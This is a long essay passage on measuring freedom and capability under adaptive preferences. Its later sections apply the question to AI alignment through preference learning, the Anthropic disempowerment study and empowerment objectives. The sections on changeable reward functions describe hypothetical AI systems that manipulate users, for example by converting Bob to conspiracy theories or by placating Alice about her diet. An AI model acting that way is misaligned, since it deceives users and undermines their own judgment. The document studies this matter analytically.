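If adapted preferences shouldn't decide how much each capability matters, one response is to leave preferences out and measure only what a person could do. Berlin's argument about the ruler who conditions his subjects' desires supports this. He used it to correct a mistake in a 1958 lecture, where he had described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. By that definition, a slave could become free by training himself to want only what his master allows. Berlin came to think that freedom depends instead on which options are open to a person, whether or not she wants them.

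In a footnote to the same lecture, Berlin doubted that anyone could add up a person's options exactly, because possibilities aren't separate objects like apples. He also thought the total depended on the number of possibilities, how easy each was to take up, whether other people had deliberately opened or closed it, how important it was to the person's own plans, and how highly her society valued it. The last two factors bring preferences back into the measurement. A slave who no longer plans a life elsewhere would attach little importance to the option of leaving, and a society that approves of slavery might too.

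### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu worked out what happens if one ignores what the options are like. They ranked menus, sets of options from which a person will pick one, and required the ranking to meet three conditions.

1. Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
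3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each condition looks reasonable. Together they allow only one ranking, which is by the number of options.

The proof uses four options, a, b, c and d. By the first condition {a} and {c} tie, so by the third they still tie after we add b to each, which gives {a, b} and {b, c}. Likewise, {b} and {d} tie, so {b, c} and {c, d} tie after we add c. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and similar steps show that any two menus of the same size tie. By the second condition {a, b} ranks above {a}, so by the third {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c} after we add c to both. Larger menus therefore always rank above smaller ones. Taking the logarithm of the number of options, as measures from information theory do, would change the scores but not the order.

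*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) weakens the conditions to find out which one contributes most to the result. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If removing the same option from two menus may also change how they compare, the new rankings all count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Foster concludes that the result comes mainly from the first condition, which is also the one that excludes any information about what the options are like. Without judging whether one option is better than another, an official can do little except count them.

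Sen objected that counting options gives the same score to three that everyone thinks bad, awful and dismal as to three that everyone thinks great, terrific and wonderful. A defender of counting could answer that Sen has confused how much choice people have with how good their options are. A man locked in a palace is more comfortable than a man locked in a cell, but he has no more choice. This is a fair answer if the aim is only to measure choice, but capability theorists can't use it. They judge how well off people are by what they are free to do, so their measure has to show that the man in the palace is better off.

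Counting also depends on how finely one divides the options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves compared someone who can travel by train or car with someone who can travel only by car but may choose a red or a blue one. The first seems to have more freedom, yet each has two options. By this count, letting Jayamma carry bricks in either a basket or a sling could have doubled her freedom. Some economists have tried to solve the problem by scoring menus on how varied their options are. This helps with the cars, but someone must first decide which differences matter. The difference between a basket and a sling seems trivial and the difference between a woman's wage and a man's does not, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what people want or what is good for them.

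### Valuing options by the tastes people might have

Foster notes that if we give up the first condition, we could give each option its own weight and add up the weights. We would then need a source for the weights, and taking them from the person's known preferences doesn't work well. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. If her preference is fixed and we value a menu by its best option, a menu with only engineering is worth as much to her as one with every profession. Sen complained about this result in consumer theory.

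The other professions become valuable if Jill isn't sure what she will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick something from it later. He assumed that they never consider a menu worse than a part of it, and that an option which adds nothing to one menu adds nothing to a larger one. He proved that anyone who ranks menus consistently in this way acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each menu by the best choice it would allow her, averaged over those tastes. The value of a menu A is then

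V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

Here s is a taste she might turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how good option x would be for her if she had that taste. For each taste, we multiply the value of the best option on the menu (the "max") by the probability of the taste. Then we add up the results. With Kreps's method, we can't distinguish a likely taste from a strong one by looking at her choice of menus, because doubling p(s) has the same effect as doubling u(x, s).

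Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that economists use this approach to measure freedom. It deals with both objections to counting options. If Jill would not prefer a dismal job to a wonderful one under any tastes she might have, adding the dismal job to a menu that contains the wonderful one does not increase her measured freedom. Nor does offering a car in a second colour if she would never care about its colour.

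Foster points out that Arrow's method can give the same ranking as counting when every possible ordering of the options is equally likely. In that case nothing distinguishes one option from another, so the value of a menu depends only on its size. Counting therefore looks less neutral than it did at first, because it ranks menus as though people were as likely to want the dismal job as the wonderful one.

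Foster's own proposal does without probabilities. Under it, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if it is at least as good for every taste the person might have. He gives the example of Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants dancing without fights and on others wants fights without dancing. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fights is better for her than a choice between two mixed films, whichever mood she is in. But if each menu is better for a different mood, Foster's method can't rank them. It also still requires a list of the tastes she might have.

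Jill could supply the list herself. Jayamma is a harder case, because if asked, she might have said there was no chance she would ever want equal pay enough to press for it. An official could instead ask what other people in her community want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 using the preferences that a reasonable person might have, and Pattanaik and Xu developed a version of this idea in 1998. Roughly, an option adds to a person's freedom if a reasonable person might choose it from her menu. This excludes the dismal job when the menu includes a good one, but it is less clear how to score a menu of only dismal options, since even a reasonable person would have to pick one.

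### What is a school worth?

Suppose a girl in a village can only stay at home and do housework, so her menu is {home}. Then a school opens and her parents say she may go, so her menu becomes {home, school}.

If we count her options, she has gone from one to two. By that measure, she would have gained just as much if her parents had let her do housework at her aunt's house instead.

Suppose an official estimates her possible tastes by surveying the women of the village, and one in a hundred says she would rather have gone to school. For simplicity, each woman's preferred option has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. The menu {home} is worth 0.99, because 99 women in 100 would want it, and the menu {home, school} is worth 1, because it contains what everyone would want. The school therefore adds 0.01. If five women in a hundred would rather work in a weaving shed than stay at home, the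 shed would add 0.05, and the official should build that first.

Finally, suppose the official ignores the survey and decides that a reasonable person in the girl's position is as likely to want school as not. The menu {home} is now worth 0.5 and {home, school} is still worth 1, so adding the school is worth 0.5, fifty times as much as before. Housework at the aunt's house would still add nothing if no reasonable person cared which house she swept. These results are more plausible, but the figure of one half is the official's own judgment.

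| How the official values the menu | {home} | {home, school} | Gain from the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Village tastes (1 in 100 wants school) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reasonable tastes (1 in 2 wants school) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The survey gives a poor answer if only one woman in a hundred wants school because none of them was ever allowed to go. The more thoroughly a village has excluded girls from school, the less a school there will be worth by this measure, which is the circularity that Elster criticised. The school's value would also change if the village's tastes shifted after it opened, as girls' ambitions did in West Bengal under women leaders. If a later survey found that forty women in a hundred wanted it, the school would be worth 0.4, although nobody's options had changed since it opened.

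The low figure might still be accurate. The teacher may rarely turn up, or there may be no work for girls who finish. Most eligible households in Hyderabad went without microloans, and many had good reasons. The official can't tell from the survey whether the women have adapted or the school is bad.

The official could instead survey a different village, where girls have been going to school for a generation. Nussbaum observes that women who have learned to read don't ask to become illiterate again, which suggests that the school would score far higher there. This is better than the official's guess because it rests on what some people actually want. But he has to choose which village to survey, and in choosing he is judging whose tastes are more trustworthy. That judgment may be easy to defend for literacy but harder for a woman deaf from birth. The same method might lead him to consult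 people who lost their hearing as adults, since they have known both conditions, and many of them might badly want it back. She could fairly answer that their tastes are not hers, and that the official is again assuming that she has adapted to something bad.

If the official refuses to weigh options, he has to treat the aunt's house and the school alike. If he weighs them by what the villagers now want, he will undervalue whatever they have learned to do without. He can avoid both problems by using some other standard, but then someone has to choose it, and the villagers may disagree with it.

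### Whatever a person might want

Sugden thinks officials shouldn't be choosing such standards. In *Measuring Opportunity*, he follows David Hume in holding that reason can't judge desires, and he adds that people often don't have stable or consistent preferences anyway. He therefore proposes to measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general rather than the ones she actually has. By this measure, the contented slave would score badly because he could satisfy few of the desires he might have had, and the girl gains from the school even if nobody in the village wants it.

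Sen also rejects actual desires as the standard, but he defines capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people value "and have reason to value". Sugden objects to the last part because someone has to decide what people have reason to value. Sen would settle this through democratic discussion, but Sugden fears that society, or theorists, will judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly, and he cites Nussbaum's work as evidence. He prefers Mill's view that people should be free to act on their own desires, whatever these are, within limits set by a fair initial distribution of resources. Mill saw no need for a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable in life.

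Mozaffar Qizilbash replied in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) that Sugden is right about a narrow version of the approach, but that Sen himself criticises that version for leaving too little room for liberty. He argues that Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have as long as they don't harm others. He also says that Sen and Nussbaum both recognise the danger that worries Sugden, that governments will apply their ideas illiberally.

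Qizilbash's reply answers the fear of coercion better than it answers the milder complaint that the official puts his judgement in place of the women's. If he gives the school a high weight, no girl has to attend it. But if he has only enough money for one building and chooses the school, five women in a hundred will go without the weaving shed they wanted. They could reasonably make that complaint even though he hasn't forced them to do anything.

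Sugden's alternative avoids this complaint, but it is difficult to use as a measure. If "preferences in general" means every conceivable preference, one menu is sure to be at least as good as another only if it contains everything on the other. This is the only test that requires no information about what anyone wants, and it does show that the girl is better off with the school. But it leaves most pairs of menus unranked. Ten possible options make 1,023 menus, and one menu contains the other in only about 11% of the pairs. The official can't use this test to compare {home, school} with {home, weaving shed}. If we instead consider only the preferences that people might plausibly have, we have to decide which those are. Sugden seems to have come to a similar view, since his 2003 article defends opportunity as a space for individuality but argues that it is impossible to measure.

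Mill's fair distribution of resources may not remove the need to measure options. A person with money doesn't need an official to list her options, but what she can buy depends on what other people will pay for. If only one family in a hundred wants schooling for a daughter, there may not be enough pupils for anyone to open a school nearby, however fairly the village has divided its money. A girl who wants to go would then have the money but no school to attend, because of what her neighbours have learned to want.

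Sugden's approach also largely leaves out how a person comes to want things. *Taking psychology seriously* examines his later work using self-determination theory, a psychological theory of the conditions under which people act from motives of their own. It calls his proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, arguing that he doesn't draw enough on psychology. This might matter in the school example. If the girl has grown up believing that lessons aren't for people like her, opening the school formally adds to her options, but she may be no more able to picture herself there than before.

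### Measuring people by their own goals

Another possibility is to base the weights on each person's considered goals, such as the hunger striker's cause. Sen calls these agency goals. A goal that someone has thought about and committed herself to seems more trustworthy than a passing desire, and no official would have to decide what is valuable.

In *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* (2009), Burchardt uses the aspirations of young people in Britain to argue that measuring people by their own goals doesn't solve the problem, because goals are as open to the charge of adaptation as preferences are. A girl from a poor family might aim to leave school at sixteen and work in a shop, and do so, while a doctor's son aims to become a surgeon and ends up as a general practitioner. If we measure them by their goals, she has succeeded completely and he has failed, though he had far more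 to choose from at every stage.

Burchardt's argument also counts against judging capability by the options a person has at a single time. The shop assistant may be free to enrol at a college now, but her sense of what life is possible for her formed over many years when she had fewer options. Qizilbash describes the reverse problem, in which a woman and her brother have the same options as adults, but she had to work harder for hers and develop "compensating abilities" because she had poorer chances as a girl. Anyone who compared only their present options would find them equal.

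## What goes wrong when an AI learns the preferences of deprived people?

The official valuing a school had to decide whose tastes to use. AI developers usually use the tastes of the person the system serves, and estimate them from what she does or says. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the preferentist approach and describes it as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values.

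### How a system learns what someone wants

Some systems learn from choices. People don't always choose what they value most, so designers usually assume only that they choose better options more often. The standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, is

P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, and U(c) is how much she values it. The sum covers every option c′ that she could have chosen. The number β measures how reliably she picks what she values. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the option she values most. To infer her values from her choices, the system considers many sets of values she might have and gives more weight to those that would have made her actual choices likely.

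Chatbots learn largely from ratings. People compare two answers and say which is better, and the same formula applies to these choices between two options. Developers use the judgments to build a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a new answer, and they train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

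In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine play on the same side. Both are scored by the person's reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she values it, but at the start only she knows the function. The machine therefore does better if it watches her, asks questions and accepts correction. Because the game defines success by her reward function, the machine can misjudge what she wants, but giving her what she wants never counts as a mistake.

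### Mistaking a closed clinic for a dislike of doctors

Suppose a woman with a bad back never visits the village clinic, and an AI health assistant has to infer why. It starts with even odds that she prefers going or staying at home, and assumes that whichever she prefers is worth one unit more to her and that β is 1. By the formula, she would stay at home on 73% of days if she preferred to, and on 27% if she preferred to go. Each day at home therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers staying there by about 2.7. After ten days, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

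But the clinic has been shut the whole time. Staying at home was her only option, so the formula should have given it a probability of 1 whatever she valued, and her ten days at home should have left the odds even. The formula was right, but the assistant applied it to the wrong list of options, so each extra day of data made its estimate worse.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one, and a robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. They also ran simulations in which a robot watched a person cross a grid containing lava and inferred her values from her route. Typically, having a wrong list of possible routes didn't affect how well the robot then performed.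 The robot did worst when it wrongly believed she could take the best route and also didn't know about some of the routes she could take. In the most extreme case, it inferred the opposite of her real values.

These were toy simulations, but deprived people may often be in the second situation. An outsider listing a woman's options may include a clinic she can't reach and leave out the neighbour who treats her on credit. The mistake is also hard to notice. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can tell its list is wrong if the person does something that isn't on it. But this check fails if she stays at home, because any list would include that option.

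Khader warned human observers against the same mistake, and the remedy is the same. Someone has to find out when the clinic opens, what the bus costs, and whether the woman's husband objects to her going. Her choices won't show all of this. In a 2018 result cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out even the absurd theory that people try to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. A system therefore always needs some assumptions about what people can do and what mistakes they make. But whether the clinic is open is a matter of fact, and once the assistant has the right answer, its estimate of her preferences recovers.

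### When the AI gets her preference right

Now suppose the clinic has reopened. It is free and close by, and nobody would stop her from going. But during the years it was shut, she gradually lost the wish to have her back treated, and she would now rather not bother. An assistant with an accurate list of her options sees her stay at home and correctly infers that she prefers to, so it stops suggesting appointments.

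More data can't reveal a problem here. Suppose her neighbour also stays at home, because she has always disliked doctors, and the two women now value the clinic and their homes exactly alike. The formula depends only on a person's options and how much she values them, not on how she came to value them, so it gives both women the same probability of making any choice. More observations therefore couldn't distinguish the two histories, and would only make the assistant more confident in its estimate of the adaptive preference.

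Other evidence might help, such as records from before the clinic closed, or her behaviour during a year in a town where everyone sees a doctor. These are versions of Elster's tests. But if they showed that she once wanted treatment, the assistant would have two sets of preferences for the same woman and couldn't learn from the data which one to serve. An assistance game doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes she has a single reward function.

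Correcting preferences for ignorance, as Harsanyi proposed, works if a woman wrongly believes that nobody can treat her back pain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they cite Sen and Nussbaum on people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive surroundings. They say that in such cases neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. Baber would expect few women to have preferences that adapted in this way.

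The problem affects today's chatbots less directly than the theory suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the people who rate answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The chatbot therefore learns their standards for a good answer. Jayamma's low expectations would affect its answers mainly through what she asked. If she asked how to make her wage last the month, and the raters thought a budget was a good answer, the chatbot would give her one. Her expectations would have more influence if developers trained the chatbot on her own ratings, or had it remember her tastes and adjust to them.

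### Preferences that the AI changes

A system can also change what a person wants and then satisfy the new preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Most alignment methods treat a person's reward function as fixed, but in this model it depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter that state.

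Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, the first round scores −100 by his current preferences. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later round scores +100. If there are more than two rounds, an AI that maximizes his total satisfaction, scoring each round by his preferences at the time, does best by converting him. It doesn't have to be programmed to manipulate Bob, because changing his mind raises the total.

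Another of their characters, Alice, is closer to the fox. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the diet, which would leave her contented but eating badly. Elster doubted that rulers could produce contentment on purpose, but a system trained on many users' reactions doesn't need a ruler's insight, because training reinforces whatever leaves people satisfied.

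If an AI scores everything by the preferences a person had at the start, it gains nothing by changing them, but Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock those preferences in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he met the AI, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories. This would be worse for Jayamma than for Alice, because Jayamma's initial preferences are already adapted. An AI that judged everything by them would give no value to a programme like the government one near Mahabubnagar, which led women to want more.

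Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each one either encourages influence that people might object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour. They also argue that the mathematics may not show which changes are good. The same numbers as in Bob's case could describe a child who hates reading lessons and later loves books, and most people would want that child to have the lessons.

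Asking people what they want may change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. A chatbot that asked Jayamma how she manages on her wage might record different preferences from one that asked what she would change about her job. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, partly by considering whether people would endorse the changes on reflection. This criterion resembles Bruckner's test and has the same problem when a woman's reflective judgments have adapted too.

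Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that if a system can satisfy wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", economists can no longer treat people's choices as independent evidence of their welfare. Neither Ruan nor Kanwal and Tran measured how much AI systems change people's preferences.

### How users rate conversations that may disempower them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: by distorting her beliefs, replacing her moral judgments with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values. They used a Claude model to grade each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" while keeping the transcripts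 private. On a test set, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Even the most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. In many of these, users asked for complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged. Users generally sought this help themselves.

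Sharma and colleagues also took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. The share was well below average in transcripts where a user had already acted against her values or adopted a judgment that wasn't her own. Users often expressed regret in these transcripts, for example by writing "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average.

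The ratings therefore reflected the harm mainly when the user had noticed it, as we would expect if Colburn is right that some influences work only while a person is unaware of them. The evidence is limited, though, because users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Some users who gave a script a thumbs up may simply have been shy and glad of the help.

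Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the kind of preference model used in training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one the model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Unlike users, who apparently liked such answers, the model didn't favor them, but it didn't penalize them either.

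The study provides little evidence about whether anyone's preferences adapted, because it looked at single conversations and couldn't follow people over time. Its definition of empowerment would also miss many adaptive preferences, because a person can meet it in any situation, even as a prisoner, if she sees her circumstances accurately and acts on her own values. Jayamma might count as fully empowered, since she presumably knew what the men earned and did what she thought reasonable.

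### Should her preferences be the target at all?

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that an AI should do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences are the wrong target but think Gabriel's principle is hard to put into practice. They propose training an AI to meet standards for its role that the people it affects would negotiate. A good general assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values, help her make an informed choice without making it for her, and leave room for her values to change.

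An assistant like this could give Jayamma her budget and also mention the law on equal pay, without having to decide whether her preference was adaptive. But the proposal depends on who negotiates the standards. If people with low expectations ask little of an assistant, or don't take part, the standards may suit those who are already well served, much as the outcome of Sen's public discussion might.

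Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour, including addiction and social pressure. A woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to filter out distorted choices, but Edelman and colleagues reply that each filter relies on a judgment from outside the person's preferences. Nussbaum made the same objection to Harsanyi's "fit state of mind".

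Edelman and colleagues want systems to record people's values along with the reasons behind them. This could help if the woman with the bad back said she had given up on the clinic because it was never open. It would help less if she said a decent woman doesn't make a fuss about pain, because that is also a reason, and she may hold it as sincerely as the wife in Westlund's example holds her view of marriage. Edelman and colleagues describe this kind of modelling as still mostly theoretical.

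Defenders of learned preferences can accept much of this criticism. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of assistance games, co-wrote the paper about Bob and Alice. The case for staying with preferences is that any other standard has to come from someone other than the user, and for a widely used chatbot that would probably be the company that built it. An official's mistaken ideas about what villagers need affect one district, but the same mistakes in a chatbot could affect millions of people. If developers taught it to discount the contentment of people who seemed deprived, it would treat deaf users in the way Barnes objected to. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even if it aims to help her.

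A machine in an assistance game also has reason to keep asking while it is uncertain, and to change what it does when the person corrects it. If Jayamma began to want equal pay, the machine could start helping her get it without anyone having to revise an official theory of what is good for her.

This protects her well against the mistake about the closed clinic, since she can say that it is shut, but less well against adaptation. The machine is uncertain only about what she wants, and that uncertainty shrinks as it observes her behavior. Only she can correct it, and she doesn't see a mistake.

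A defender could answer by making some of the uncertainty permanent. However many days the woman with the bad back stays at home, the assistant would keep some probability that she would want treatment if the clinic had never closed, and would mention the clinic now and then. This seems sensible, but data about her choices can't determine how large that probability should be. The designers would have to choose it, as the official chose one half for the school. If they set it very low, the assistant will soon stop mentioning the clinic, and if they set it high, it will keep pressing treatment on her neighbour, who has never liked doctors.

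## How do AI objectives that measure a person's options work?

The designers of the health assistant would not have to choose that probability if its objective did not depend on what the woman wants. An option-based objective rewards an AI for preserving or expanding a person's options and leaves her to choose among them. To train a system this way, designers have to express what she could bring about as a number. Most have started from mutual information, a measure from information theory of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

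### Mutual information

Suppose a woman is in a room with two doors, one to a kitchen and one to a courtyard, and is equally likely to use either. Someone who doesn't know which door she will choose is as unsure about where she will end up as about a fair coin toss. This much uncertainty is one bit. Someone who knows her choice has no uncertainty left, so her choice gives one bit of information about the outcome. In symbols,

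I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is her action and S is the state that follows. H(S) is the entropy of S, or our uncertainty about it. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each state by the base-two logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign. H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once we know her action.

Mutual information is lower when her choice makes less difference to where she ends up. If both doors open onto the courtyard, she gets there whichever she picks, and the mutual information is zero. If the doors open onto a confusing passage, so that she reaches the room she chose three times in four and the other room otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

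Mutual information also falls if she rarely uses one of the doors. Suppose both doors work but she goes to the courtyard 99 times in 100. An observer is already almost sure where she will be, so he learns little from seeing her choice, and the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Her doors work as well as in the first case, and only her habits differ. Anyone using mutual information to measure her options therefore has to decide whether her habits should affect the result.

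### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which ignores habits. It is the highest mutual information that any way of acting could produce:

empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S | s)

Here s is the state she starts from, A is now a sequence of actions, and S is the state at the end of the sequence. A way of acting, p(A), gives a probability to each sequence. The woman who nearly always goes to the courtyard has an empowerment of one bit, because the mutual information would be one bit if she used the doors equally often. She never has to act on these probabilities, which are used only in the calculation. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information that a channel such as a noisy telephone line can carry. In this case her actions are the message and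 the environment is the line.

If each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Four doors to four different rooms give her two bits of empowerment, and eight doors to eight different rooms give her three. In this case, empowerment ranks situations the way Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule ranks menus, except that two actions with the same result count only once.

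Researchers at first mostly used empowerment to give a machine a motive of its own, so that it would seek out positions from which it could do many things. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, instead trained machines to raise a person's empowerment. The machine's reward was

reward = general reward + c × (the person's empowerment)

The general reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much her empowerment counts. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors around a person. One is too small for her, and two others lead to the same place. The robot gains nothing by opening all four, because she can reach just as many places if it opens the right two.

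Du and colleagues first tested the method on a grid, where a simulated person headed straight for a goal square but heavy blocks stood in her way. The helper could move the blocks but didn't know which square was her goal. They compared it with a helper that used goal inference, which kept a list of squares she might want and updated their probabilities as she moved. The list held either every square on the grid or only two, and in some trials the two-square list left out her true goal. Sometimes two blocks trapped her in a corner, and sometimes four surrounded her in the centre. Each result comes from 100 trials, and a trial failed if she had not reached her goal after 1,000 steps.

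| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: average steps | Centre: success | Centre: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, fast approximation | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
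| Helper that knew the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked best when the helper's list of possible goals was short and included the person's real goal. Otherwise, the helper sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, and because she wasn't moving, the helper learned nothing more about what she wanted. The empowerment helper had no list of goals and didn't get stuck like this, but when the person was in the centre, she needed almost twice as many steps as with well-informed goal inference. The averages leave out failed trials, so the low step counts for goal inference with a long list cover only the half of trials that succeeded.

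Success here meant reaching a goal that the simulated person had from the start. The helper did not know the goal, but the researchers had to give the person one to score the helper.

Empowerment takes too long to calculate exactly in most realistic settings, so Du and colleagues instead had a program try random actions from a given state and measured how widely the final states varied. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues later used a related idea, rewarding an agent for increasing the number of states that another agent could reach.

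### The copilot that kept the lander steady

Du and colleagues tested their approximation with people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most players find it very difficult. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. It received the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags' location. The researchers trained one copilot with a reward for landing in the right place, and another with the same reward plus a bonus for empowerment.

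The first tests used simulated players. One player took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed successfully in about 12% of games by itself, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowerment copilot. Another player tended to repeat its previous action, and the empowerment bonus made almost no difference to its results.

Twenty people then practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, in varying order, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. They also rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players'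 comments suggested that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control of its sideways movement.

The study shows that a bonus for empowerment can help real people, but it doesn't test empowerment as a substitute for a goal. Both copilots earned rewards during training for landing between the flags, which was also the players' assigned task and the measure of success. The researchers also had to keep the weight on the bonus low, because too high a weight tended to make the copilot override the player and hover. This makes sense because a craft in the air can still come down in many places, but it can't move once it has landed.

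### Effective empowerment

To calculate a person's empowerment, one has to know what would happen if she behaved in ways she never has. An AI that learns by watching her can observe only how she does behave. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore dropped the search for the best way of acting and calculated mutual information under the person's current behaviour. They call the result effective empowerment:

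effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is her state at that time, and s⁺ is her state a random number of steps later. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to influence further in the future. Because the formula adds up her influence over time, an assistant can earn reward by putting her in a position where her later actions will matter. Assistants that considered only her influence at the next step did much worse in tests.

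The woman who goes to the courtyard 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits of effective empowerment from her two doors. If the kitchen door had been locked and an assistant unlocked it, her empowerment would rise from zero to one bit, but her effective empowerment would rise only to 0.08 bits as long as she kept to her habit. Myers and colleagues see this dependence on behaviour as an advantage because it directs the assistant towards states the person may want to reach.

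To estimate effective empowerment, they train neural networks on a guessing task. Given a situation and a batch of possible later states, a network has to pick out the one that really followed. One network receives the person's action as an input, and another has to guess without it. If the first does much better, her action must have made a large difference. From the two networks' scores, the researchers can estimate the logarithm of

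P(later state | situation, her action) / P(later state | situation)

give or take a constant. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information. When the woman does go to the kitchen, for example, knowing her action raises the probability that she will be there from 0.01 to 1. The ratio is 100, and its logarithm is about 6.6 bits. But this happens only once in 100 times, and on the other 99 occasions the ratio is barely above 1, which is why the average is 0.08. The assistant receives the estimated logarithm as its reward and learns by trial and error which of its own actions increase it.

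Myers and colleagues tested the method on harder versions of the grid with blocks. With two blocks, their assistant eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' approximation, though it took longer to learn. With five or more, it did much better than the approximation, which did worse than a helper that moved at random.

They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant and its partner scored 91 on average, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random, 39 when it estimated the partner's rewards from the partner's behaviour, and 5 when it used the older approximation. In a ring-shaped kitchen they scored 8.4, against about 6 for each of the alternatives. In a third kitchen they scored 72, against 60 for reward inference and 59 for random movement. The alternatives were weak, since random movement roughly matched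 or beat the two older methods in all three kitchens.

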